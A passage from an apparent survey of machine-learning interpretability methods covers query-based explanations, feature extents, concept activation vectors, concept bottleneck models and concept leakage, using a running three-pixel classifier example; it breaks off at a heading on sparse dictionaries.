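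The first question is the same for every input, but later ones depend on the earlier answers. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, each query revealed a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. For an image of a 6, the first patch, near the center, made "1" the most likely class. A patch slightly lower showed a horizontal stroke, which left 2, 3, 6 and 8. After four patches, the probability of a 6 was above 90 percent.

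The three-pixel classifier is harder for this method than handwriting. Asking whether pixel 1 is black leaves four images, two from each class, whatever the answer. The uncertainty about the class stays at 1 bit, so the gain is 0. The same is true of pixel 2 and pixel 3. A procedure that stopped as soon as no query was informative would stop before asking anything. Chattopadhyay and colleagues guard against this by requiring the gains to stay low for several further questions. Once the procedure has asked about pixel 1, asking about pixel 2 gains the full bit. If it breaks ties at random, it needs 2⅓ questions on average, because a third of the time it begins with the useless pixel 3.

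If the list also includes the query "Are pixels 1 and 2 equal?", that query gains 1 bit immediately, and one question is enough for every image. The answer "yes" has twice the coverage of fixing both pixels, as does fixing the difference between them. No anchor made of single-pixel conditions can match that coverage, because "equal" isn't a combination of fixed values. Covering the same images takes two anchors, one for both pixels black and one for both white. The allowed queries or conditions therefore determine what can be explained and how briefly.

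But a longer list of questions isn't always better. The question "Are pixels 1 and 2 equal?" simply restates the classifier, and it works as an explanation only because people already understand equality. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that if Q contains every yes-or-no question whose answer depends only on the class, the procedure needs between H(Y) and H(Y) + 1 questions on average, where H(Y) is the class entropy. For 200 equally likely bird species, that is an average of at most 8.6 questions, but they would be questions like "Is it one of these hundred species?", which explain nothing. For lists that people would want to use, nobody has proved how close this greedy procedure comes to the shortest possible explanations.

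The table shows the results of Chattopadhyay and colleagues on four datasets. The last column gives the best accuracy they knew of for a model with no restriction on its input.

| Dataset | Query list | Average questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with all answers | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 676 patches | 5.2 | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 676 patches | 14.5 | 85.6% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
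| CUB-200 (bird species) | 312 attributes | 14.7 | 76.7% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| HuffPost (news topics) | 1,000 words | 199.3 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 86.5% |

Stopping early reduces accuracy much less than relying on the list does, except on handwritten digits. On news topics, stopping early lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, but even with all 1,000 answers the procedure is almost 15 points below the unrestricted model. An ordinary neural network given the same 1,000 answers did no better. Each query tests only whether a word is present, so the answers leave out word order. The explanations are also long. A headline with its description contains fewer than nine of the listed words on average, so nearly all the answers are "no".

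Patch size involves a similar compromise. The procedure needed 21.1 questions per digit when each query was a single pixel and only 4.6 when it was a 4 × 4 patch, but those patches revealed 54.7 pixels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose 3 × 3 patches because a single pixel means little to a person and a large patch contains too many things.

### Learning which question to ask

Calculating the information gain requires a model of how all the answers and the class vary together. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a generative model for this and sampled from it before every question, which took about 47 seconds each time on handwritten digits.

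Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) avoid the generative model in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* by training two networks together. A querier takes the answers so far and picks the next query. A classifier takes the same answers plus the new one and predicts the class. Training minimizes the classifier's expected error, measured by cross-entropy, over many different sets of previous answers. With a perfect classifier, this error equals the uncertainty about the class that remains after the new answer. The uncertainty before the query doesn't depend on which query is chosen, so minimizing the remaining uncertainty maximizes the information gain. They prove that the ideal querier chooses the same queries as Information Pursuit, although a real network only approximates this.

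Choosing a question now took 0.11 seconds. On a dataset of synthetic patients with 200 possible diseases, the method's diagnosis was right 68 percent of the time after 20 questions about symptoms, compared with 56 percent for the best earlier method. On two medical datasets with about 500 training cases each, a method that used a generative model did slightly better, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues had predicted for small samples.

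### Who writes the list?

Someone has to write the list of queries. If a model distinguishes two diseases by something that isn't on the list, no sequence of questions from it will reveal the difference. Anchors have the same weakness, because someone has to decide whether their conditions refer to words, columns or patches of an image.

One reply is that users should choose the list of questions, because a doctor and a patient need the same diagnosis explained in different vocabulary. This is reasonable where experts have already agreed on the relevant questions, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues concede that the method is limited by the need to find a list that is understandable, sufficient and quick to use.

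A language model can write the list of queries instead. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the useful visual attributes of every class. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, to answer the queries. On bird species, they compared GPT-3's 518 queries with 312 human-written attributes, using CLIP to answer both lists. After 96 queries, accuracy was about 7 points higher with GPT-3's list. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes, 30 queries were enough for 94 percent accuracy.

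Chan and colleagues argue that such a list doesn't need cleaning up, because Information Pursuit does not select bad queries. A query with the same answer for every image gains 0 bits, and so does a duplicate of an earlier query. They also expect the method to pass over queries that simply name a class. With 200 equally likely species, "Is it a blue jay?" gains only 0.05 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the species. But this last argument holds only at the start. Once the choice is between a blue jay and one other species, the same query gains a full bit, so the explanation ends with a query that names the class.

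A list can also be learned from data. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) collected about 300,000 candidate phrases from language models and selected fewer than 1,000 for each dataset. Each query on the list is a point in the space where CLIP represents phrases. Training alternates between improving the two networks and moving the points to reduce classification errors. Each point is treated as the nearest candidate phrase, so the queries stay readable. The learned lists beat lists written by a language model on all six image datasets, with 84 percent accuracy after 50 questions on a 100-class version of ImageNet. They were still less accurate than an unrestricted network that used CLIP's representations directly.

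Once the list is automated, the hard part is getting accurate answers. With CLIP answering, Chan and colleagues reached 64 percent accuracy on bird species, compared with 74 percent for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the class from a weighted sum of concept scores. They attribute the gap to CLIP's weakness on fine detail. They also gave their classifier CLIP's raw scores rather than yes or no answers. Kolek and colleagues object that a score carries more information than whether something is present, so a reader who sees only the phrase doesn't know what the classifier learned from it. Kolek's group converts the scores to yes or no, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

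Even a "yes" can mean something other than what the query's wording suggests. In one example, CLIP wrongly answers "yes" to a query about an anemone, but the procedure still correctly identifies a jellyfish. The classifier was trained on CLIP's answers and has learned what a "yes" to "anemone" usually goes with. The sequence of answers accurately records what the classifier used, but to know what each answer refers to, someone would have to check which images get a "yes".

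## Features as sets of inputs

The images that get a "yes" to a query form a set, and on the most general definition, a feature is a set of this kind. Logicians call the set of things that a term applies to its extension, or extent. Likewise, the extent of a feature is the set of all inputs that have it. This definition doesn't depend on how someone describes or computes the set.

All the kinds of feature that explanations use pick out sets:

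- A mask, applied to an input x, picks out every input with the same values as x at the visible positions.
- An anchor picks out every input that meets its conditions.
- An answer to a query picks out every input with that answer, and a series of answers picks out the overlap of several such sets.
- A concept such as "striped" picks out every image that counts as striped.
- A direction picks out a set once it has a threshold. The activations whose component along the direction reaches the threshold fill what Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats as a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

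Precision and coverage depend only on a feature's extent, the set of inputs it applies to. Anyone who knows both extents can therefore compare a patch of pixels with a direction, even though one is a piece of an image and the other is a vector.

### How many sets each method can name

The eight three-pixel images form 2⁸ = 256 sets. A rule that fixes pixels can make each pixel black, make it white or leave it free, so such rules define 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sets. The set where pixels 1 and 2 are equal, {000, 001, 110, 111}, isn't one of them, because fixing any pixel excludes at least one of these four images and fixing none includes all eight.

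| Allowed descriptions | Sets they can name | Can they name "pixels 1 and 2 are equal"? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel values | 27 | No |
| Fixed pixel values and the query "Are pixels 1 and 2 equal?" | 33 | Yes |
| A weighted sum of the pixels, with a threshold | 104 | No |
| A direction in the hidden layer, with a threshold | 8 | Yes |

A straight line can separate any of the hidden layer's three activations from the other two, which gives 2³ = 8 sets, including the empty set. The condition h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1/2 picks out the images with equal pixels. But no direction in this layer can pick out "pixel 1 is black", because 100 and 010 have the same activation. The second network, whose hidden units respond to a difference between the two pixels, also gives eight sets, but only four of them match sets from the first network.

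### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz base their *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* on two sets that are easy to confuse. One contains the inputs that receive a given explanation, and the other contains the inputs that the explanation is true of. Let f be the classifier, let e(x) be the explanation that a method gives for input x, and draw another input x′ at random from those that occur in practice. Then

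consistency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)),

sufficiency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′).

Averaging over all inputs x gives a score for the whole method. In one example, a classifier labels a photograph of a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency concerns only the photographs that receive this explanation, while sufficiency also covers photographs that contain a zebra but receive a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

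The two measures can differ. Suppose a method explains 110 and 111 with "pixel 1 is black", and 100 and 101 with "pixel 1 is black and pixel 2 is white". The first explanation has a consistency of 1, because the method gives it only for images that get the answer 1. Its sufficiency is only 1/2, because it is also true of 100 and 101. A reader who sees only "pixel 1 is black" learns nothing about why the answer was 1.

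For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision, and consistency has no fixed relation to it. One anchor from a model of people's incomes was true of 7,438 records, 95 percent of which got the same prediction. The algorithm had assigned the anchor to 2,364 of those records, all of which got the same prediction.

SHAP has perfect consistency. Its scores add up to the model's output minus a fixed baseline, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. In the three-pixel example, SHAP assigns the scores 1/4, 1/4 and 0 to exactly the four images in which pixels 1 and 2 are equal.

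LIME can fail even on a model much like the three-pixel classifier. Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to a model that takes two numbers and answers 1 if they have the same sign. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get opposite answers, but LIME gave the second number an importance of 0.44 and the first number none in both cases. The sign of the first number doesn't change near either point, so LIME measures only the effect of the second. Sufficiency is hard to apply to either LIME or SHAP, because it is unclear which other inputs a list of scores is meant to apply to.

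### Explanations that never recur

The consistency of an explanation can't be measured from a sample in which it appears only once. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by comparing two methods on an infinite set of inputs, half of them in each class. The first method gives every input a unique explanation, so its consistency and sufficiency are both 1. The second method pairs each input with one from the other class and gives both the same explanation, so its scores are both 1/2. With probability 1, a finite random sample of any size contains no complete pair, so it can't be used to tell the two methods apart.

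The same problem appeared in a test on film reviews, where one method explained each review by highlighting all of its words. Its true scores for consistency and sufficiency are both 1, but the estimates were 0, because no two reviews were identical and the estimator counts any explanation that applies to only one review as a failure. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the linear model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Anchors scored 0.54 and 0.61, and highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48.

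The sample that an auditor needs grows in proportion to the number of different explanations, and making explanations coarser reduces that number. When Dasgupta and colleagues rounded SHAP's scores on the income data to one decimal place, its estimated consistency rose from 0.02 to 0.95. However, the proof that SHAP is perfectly consistent doesn't cover the rounded scores, because they are a different explanation.

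The difficulty remains even when users pool their information. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who collect many decisions and explanations from a provider they don't trust and check whether these are consistent with each other. The auditors can need an impractically large number of queries when inputs have many dimensions, especially if each explanation holds only close to its own input. A provider could then make up explanations undetected.

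### A graph of inputs and evidence

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) represents features only by which inputs have them, without describing them. Inputs and certificates are the vertices of a graph, where a certificate is anything that could serve as evidence for a class. An edge joins an input to a certificate if the input can show that certificate. The extent of a certificate is the set of inputs joined to it, and its precision for a class is the share of those inputs that belong to the class.

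In the three-pixel graph, the feature "pixel 1 is black" has edges to four images. Two of them, 110 and 111, are in class 1, and the other two, 100 and 101, are not, so the feature's precision for class 1 is 1/2. The feature "pixels 1 and 2 are equal" also has four edges, all to images in class 1, so its precision is 1. Wäldchen uses such graphs to prove bounds on misleading evidence, and these bounds hold equally for image cutouts, anchors and queries.

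The graph also shows two weaknesses of extents. If every photograph in a collection that shows a ship also shows water, and every one that shows water also shows a ship, then "ship" and "water" have the same edges and count as one feature. A large patch of a photograph rarely recurs, so it usually has only one edge and therefore a precision of 1, regardless of what it shows.

### The set that explains nothing

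The set of all inputs for which the model answers 1 has perfect precision, and no other set with perfect precision for that answer has greater coverage. But saying that an input belongs to this set doesn't explain why the model answered 1, because it only repeats that the model gave that answer.

Mullins (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, recognized this problem and required an explanation to be a "definably simple" region. Mullins used balls, so an explanation of the model's answer at a point is a ball that contains the point and in which every other point gets the same answer. A larger ball is a better explanation. Points therefore get only weak explanations if they lie in a small region that the model formed to fit a few odd training cases.

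Mullins proves that, among classifiers with at least two classes, only the two-class linear classifier allows balls of unlimited size at every point not on its boundary. Because that boundary is flat, a ball of any size can contain a point without crossing the boundary, however close the point is to it. But simple geometry doesn't guarantee a readable explanation, since a linear classifier with 10,000 weights also gets this perfect score, and few people could follow how it classifies an input.

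A method can also limit the vocabulary, the length of a description or the number of different explanations, and limiting the number of explanations makes the method easier to audit. In the three-pixel example, however, no limit on the sets themselves could be enough. The good explanation "pixels 1 and 2 are equal" and the empty explanation "the model answers 1" both have the extent {000, 001, 110, 111}, so they differ only in their descriptions.

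Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille founded in the early 1980s, pairs a set with its description. It starts from a table of which objects have which attributes. A formal concept is a pair (A, B), where the extent A contains all the objects that have every attribute in B, and the intent B contains all the attributes that the objects in A share. Either one determines the other, so the pair is redundant, as *Meta-Modelling in Formal Concept Analysis* (2024) acknowledges. The benefit is that both are as large as possible, because no other object has all the attributes in B and the objects in A share no other attribute.

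For the three-pixel images, the six attributes are "pixel 1 is black", "pixel 1 is white", and the same pair for pixels 2 and 3. The images 000 and 110 share only the attribute "pixel 3 is white". Four images have that attribute, so the concept consists of those four images and that one attribute. The four images in which pixels 1 and 2 are equal share no attribute. Every image satisfies an empty list of attributes, so the concept formed from these four contains all eight images. The possible extents are the 27 sets described earlier and the empty set. Equality becomes a concept only if someone adds it to the table as an attribute.

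Adding attributes to an intent never enlarges the extent, so the concepts form a hierarchy. Xiong argues that language models contain such hierarchies, with a half-space for each attribute. "Bird" might be the overlap of the half-spaces for "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and "eagle" the part of that region that also lies in the half-space for "can hunt". Experiments on five groups of words, including animals and foods, supported this. GPT-4o supplied the attributes and labeled which words had them, so the experiments compared models' vectors with another model's labels.

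### Predictive features that people cannot see

Some sets may be useful to a model and still have no description that a person would recognize. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For any threshold, the inputs where f exceeds it form a set. If the class y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average E[y·f(x)] is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary changes every input, within fixed limits, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

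In the three-pixel example, let f be +1 when pixels 1 and 2 are equal and −1 otherwise. The usefulness of f is 1, the highest possible value. But if the adversary can flip one pixel, the average falls to −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful features of this fragile kind. They altered the CIFAR-10 training images very slightly, so that a trained classifier assigned each one to a different class. A dog might still look like a dog to a person, but the classifier would assign it to the cat class. They labeled the altered images with the new classes, trained a new classifier on them, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new classifier should have done no better than chance, which is 10 percent.

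Accuracy was 95.3 percent after normal training, 63.3 percent when they chose the new classes at random, and 43.7 percent when each class always changed to the same other class. The 43.7 percent result is more convincing than the 63.3 percent result because in that case the visible features were consistently associated with the wrong class, so a classifier that had learned them would have scored below chance.

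Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to a model as long as the model relies on such features. A method that shows only recognizable shapes would hide part of what the model uses. They propose changing how models are trained to address this.

Two later works qualify these results. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what labels computers had given to adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a classifier. They guessed most of the images' labels at rates well above chance, so people may be able to see some of these features after all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. The inputs that trigger a bug also form a set, but there is no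 reason to expect another model trained on the same data to respond to them in the same way.

### Regions that the network draws

A network also sorts inputs by which of its units are active, meaning above zero, and these sets need no outside description. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that inputs with the same pattern of active units form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and gives the linear inequalities that define it. Within each polytope, the network reduces to weighted sums plus constants. The three-pixel classifier sorts its images into {110, 111}, {000, 001} and the other four.

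Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes in which the network performs similar calculations. A direction alone doesn't show how far its meaning extends. When they scaled up one layer's activation for a photograph of a cougar, without changing its direction, the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah". They hoped that the boundaries between polytopes would show where a direction's meaning changes.

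The evidence was mixed. In a trained image classifier, polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the gap widened in later layers. An untrained network did not have this pattern. In the language model GPT-2, grouping activations by their active units also grouped similar meanings. But directions from a standard statistical method mostly had single meanings as well, and the scaled-up activations often changed class where there were few boundaries. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, and Black and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

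Combining polytopes with formal concept analysis can make them readable. Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, does this for small networks, turning their regions into logical formulas that classify as well as the original networks.

For larger models, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues learned the regions from data instead of deriving them from the units (*From Directions to Regions*, 2026). They fitted up to 32,000 overlapping regions to 100 million activations from each layer they studied in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google. Each region has a center and ten directions in which activations vary around it. In most settings, pushing an activation toward a region's center produced the intended change in the model's output more effectively than using a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

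Some of these regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others cover a broad theme such as films. An activation belongs to each region with some probability, so someone has to pick a cutoff before a region has definite boundaries. Emotions span several neighboring regions, so someone also has to decide which of them to include.

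## Features as human concepts

A person must already know what fear is to decide which regions of activation space count as "fear". Many researchers think that explanations should start from concepts like this, because explanations are for people. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who wants to know whether a model used the size and spiky outline of a lung nodule, not just its pixel values.

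Some evidence suggests that people have trouble using explanations in pixels, such as heat maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained classifiers on photographs with captions written into them, such as "cab" under a picture of a cab. They then tested the classifiers on photographs without captions to find out whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at heat maps and judged which of these mattered more to the classifier. They were right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Nobody in this test saw an explanation based on concepts, so it doesn't show whether concepts would have helped people more.

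### A direction for "striped"

The alternative that Kim and colleagues propose is to find a direction for each concept, called a concept activation vector. To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier that recognizes zebras, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. They needn't come from the training data, and 30 images per concept were enough in one case.
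2. Record the activations of both sets at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the striped side.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the activation a moves along v. This sensitivity is ∇h(a) · v, where h(a) is the zebra score as a function of the activation. The share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity is the concept's TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors").
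4. Repeat this with new random images, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5.

The last step matters because any set of images produces some direction, even a set chosen at random.

In the three-pixel example, suppose someone labels an image "alike" when pixels 1 and 2 are equal. In the hidden layer, the line h₁ + h₂ = 1/2 separates these images from the others, and the direction perpendicular to it is (1, 1). The output is h₁ + h₂, so moving in this direction raises the output for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. In the second network, the same labels give the direction (−1, −1), and moving in that direction also raises the output. The same concept therefore explains both networks, although their hidden units respond to opposite things.

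A person who doesn't think of the concept "alike" gets no useful direction. The labels "pixel 1 is black" and "pixel 2 is black" both give the direction (1, −1). Moving along it raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the output doesn't change. "Pixel 3 is black" gives no direction, because pixel 3 has no effect on the activation.

Kim and colleagues found that two widely used image classifiers relied on stripes to recognize zebras and on red to recognize fire engines. The t-test removed a direction for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras in one layer. The classifiers were also sensitive to the concept "female" when recognizing aprons, although nobody had trained them to recognize gender.

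The most useful result came from a model that grades eye disease in diabetics. When it graded mild cases, it was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate cases. The model often mistook mild cases for moderate, and the doctor the researchers consulted wanted it to give the aneurysms less weight.

### Building the concepts into the model

A concept activation vector doesn't give the doctor a way to do that. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argue that even a direction that predicts a concept well doesn't show how to change that concept alone. The network also may not have learned the concept clearly. The linear classifiers they fitted to an ordinary bird classifier's activations got 9 percent of the concept labels wrong.

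They solve this by training the model on the concepts. The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the image, and the second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In "independent" training, the two parts learn separately, and the second uses the correct concept labels. In "sequential" training, the first part learns first, and the second then learns from its predictions. In "joint" training, the two parts learn together by minimizing the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

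| Training | Error on 200 bird species | Error in knee X-ray grade (scale 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck models got only about 3 percent of the bird concepts wrong. The task was somewhat artificial, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote.

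The main benefit is that people can correct the predicted concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, they can change that one value and see what grade the model would have predicted without the spur. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with radiologists' values lowered the error in the X-ray grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

### Regions and vocabularies

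Both methods so far give each concept a single number, and a concept activation vector also assumes that a flat boundary separates the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network's activations need not be arranged this way. Suppose that tigers, lions, zebras and cows form four clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. Although a straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, none can separate the striped tigers and zebras from the lions and cows.

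Likewise, no weighted sum of the pixels in the three-pixel example separates the "alike" images from the others, so "alike" has no direction until the hidden layer creates one.

Crabbé and van der Schaar instead represent a concept by a region, which may consist of several separate clusters. They fit a classifier that uses each activation's closeness to labeled examples. A class's score for the concept is the share of its images that fall inside the region. For birds, these scores correlated at 0.86 with the share of images that people had labeled with the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores.

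This comparison is unfair to TCAV, which measures whether more of a concept would raise the class's score, not how common the concept is. Every image of a class could fall inside a concept's region even if the classifier ignored the concept.

Collecting examples for each concept takes work, and image-text models such as CLIP make it unnecessary by turning any phrase into a direction. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions, after removing near-duplicates. They write CLIP's activation z for an image as a weighted sum of the phrases' directions by minimizing

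‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where the columns of C are the directions and w contains the weights. The penalty λ leaves 5 to 20 phrases per image. Negative weights aren't allowed because most concepts have no opposite. Nobody knows what the negative of "tiger" would be.

The phrases can reveal coincidental patterns in a dataset. The phrases for monarch butterflies often included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly photographs the researchers checked contained purple flowers. Removing "glasses" and "eyewear" from the sums for photographs of faces lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88 to 69 percent, but lowered accuracy at identifying gender only from 97 to 96 percent.

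### Testing whether a concept matters

A score for a concept may be high by chance. Teneggi and Sulam test concepts in a way that limits how often this leads to a false conclusion. They measure a concept by the activation's component along its direction, and distinguish three claims that a test might reject:

- Across all inputs, the model's output is independent of the concept.
- The output is independent of the concept once we know all the other concepts. "Stick" may predict the answer "dog" but add nothing to "tail" and "paws".
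- For one particular input, also fixing this concept at its observed value makes no difference to the distribution of outputs, given the values of some other concepts.

Each test works like a series of bets. For the first claim, the test takes two images and swaps their concept scores. If the output and the concept are independent, the swapped pairs of output and score are as likely as the real ones, so nobody can make money on average by betting on the difference. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes part of it in each round. Under independence, the probability of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. With α = 0.05, the test can reject independence when the bettor reaches 20 units, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, however many rounds it took. Concepts rank as more important when bets on them reach this threshold sooner.

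Testing many concepts gives more chances for a false discovery, so the threshold has to rise. With 20 concepts, the first must reach 20/0.05 = 400 units, the second 200, the third 133, and so on. On average, at most 5 percent of the concepts declared important will then be false discoveries.

The second and third tests need samples from a conditional distribution, such as the likely values of one concept given the others. Teneggi and Sulam estimate these distributions from data, which is feasible for about 20 concepts. The guarantee assumes that the samples come from the true conditional distributions.

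"Important" also has a narrow meaning here, because the third test controls errors about statistical dependence, not about what the model uses. In one experiment, a network counted colored digits in images where the number of red threes depended partly on the number of green fives. The test found green fives important to the predicted number of red threes whenever the image contained orange threes. A heat map highlighted only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam consider misleading. But a network that looked only at red threes and counted them perfectly would get the same test result, because the two numbers are related in the data.

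It also tests the concept's score rather than the concept. In the three-pixel network, the score for "pixel 1 is black" is the component along (1, −1), which is proportional to h₁ − h₂. This difference is 1 when pixels 1 and 2 are both black, −1 when both are white and 0 otherwise. The answer is 1 exactly when the score isn't 0, so with enough data the first test would rightly find that the answer depends on the score. But knowing only the color of pixel 1 doesn't help predict the answer.

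In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) seek a different guarantee by using a game in which a prover shows selected concepts to a verifier, but this guarantee depends on two constants that cannot in general be estimated from data.

### Scores that carry extra information

The score for "pixel 1 is black" is an example of leakage, which is a serious problem for concept bottleneck models. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the answer y when we already know the yes-or-no concepts c:

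I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

In the three-pixel example, knowing the color of pixel 1 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and also knowing the score leaves none. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, which is all the information about the answer. A bottleneck model with this one concept could answer perfectly, but its explanation would name a pixel whose color alone gives no information about the answer.

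Trained models do this too. In an experiment from *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), the concepts were uninformative about the answer by design, but a model that used continuous concept scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers converted the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should with uninformative concepts.

A long list of concepts makes leakage easier. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in a space of d dimensions, scores for randomly chosen directions almost certainly keep them separable once the number of directions is proportional to d. High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything. To make leakage harder, the paper spreads the concepts over a hierarchy of smaller decisions. With m decisions, it would take m times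 as many random concepts to keep the classes separable.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two simpler remedies: using yes-or-no concepts and training the two parts of the model separately. These can lower accuracy. Koh and colleagues' independent training uses both remedies, and its error on birds was about 4 points higher than with joint training.

Measuring leakage doesn't show whether a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

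Some researchers think leakage is worth tolerating. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its concepts can substantially reduce its task accuracy. Debole, Passerini and colleagues write in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) that leakage has sometimes made models more robust when people correct their concepts. These are good reasons to use a leaky model, but they don't make its concept scores a reliable explanation.

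### Concepts that mean something else to the machine

A concept's name can also mislead when the model has learned the concept differently from how people understand it. Kim and colleagues made a direction for "CEO" from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because the direction had picked up things that usually appear with CEOs, such as their suits.

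Debole and colleagues studied this problem in bottleneck models that learn from machine-made labels instead of human ones. They compared labels from three image-text models with the correct labels on three datasets. On birds, the best labeler had a precision of 97 percent and found 90 percent of the concepts present. On photographs of celebrities, the best figures were 69 and 67 percent. On computer-generated shapes, CLIP, which they judged the best of the three on that dataset, scored about 30 percent on both measures.

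A model could get its concepts wrong and still answer well. One bottleneck model trained with CLIP had to detect a red pill among the shapes. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for its answers but 0.31 for its concepts. A model trained on correct labels scored 0.99 for both. A user who checked only the answers would have had little reason to doubt the explanations.

Machine labels may improve. Debole and colleagues used fairly small labelers and expected that larger ones might do better, at a higher cost, so their figures are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do. But better labels don't prevent leakage. On the celebrity photographs, the model trained on human labels still scored 0.41 on a leakage scale from 0 to 1.

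An earlier paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), reached a harsher conclusion. It used other explanation methods to see which parts of an image each concept depended on, and found nothing that corresponded to the concepts' meanings. This evidence is only as reliable as those methods, which have their own problems.

### Knowledge without a word

Finally, a model may use patterns that people have no word for. The classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained on altered photographs learned from patterns that people didn't notice and that no list of familiar concepts would have included.

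SpLiCE gives a rough idea of how much a large vocabulary misses. Its sums of phrases classify images almost as well as CLIP's own activations, but they often reproduce those activations no better than sums of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is meaningless noise, such as lighting and camera angle. But their examples include the phrases "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so there are words for some of this supposed noise. The rest might be noise or something useful that nobody has named.

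Part of the gap is easy to close. The vocabulary contained only one- and two-word phrases, so it left out many ImageNet animals with longer names, such as "American Staffordshire terrier". Adding these names improved accuracy considerably. People can also learn new concepts, and Kim and colleagues hoped that studying a network with superhuman abilities might help people improve their own.

Whether this will be enough depends on how similar models' concepts are to ours. Ronge and colleagues describe two opposing views, one of which is the natural abstraction hypothesis that people and language models tend to arrive at similar concepts. In a 2024 survey, Bereska and Gavves found no principled reason to expect this of the features that researchers extract from language models, and warned that features might become harder to interpret as models grow. With methods that find directions without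 labels, researchers don't have to guess a model's concepts in advance, but they then have to work out what each direction means.

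## Features as directions found by sparse dictionaries

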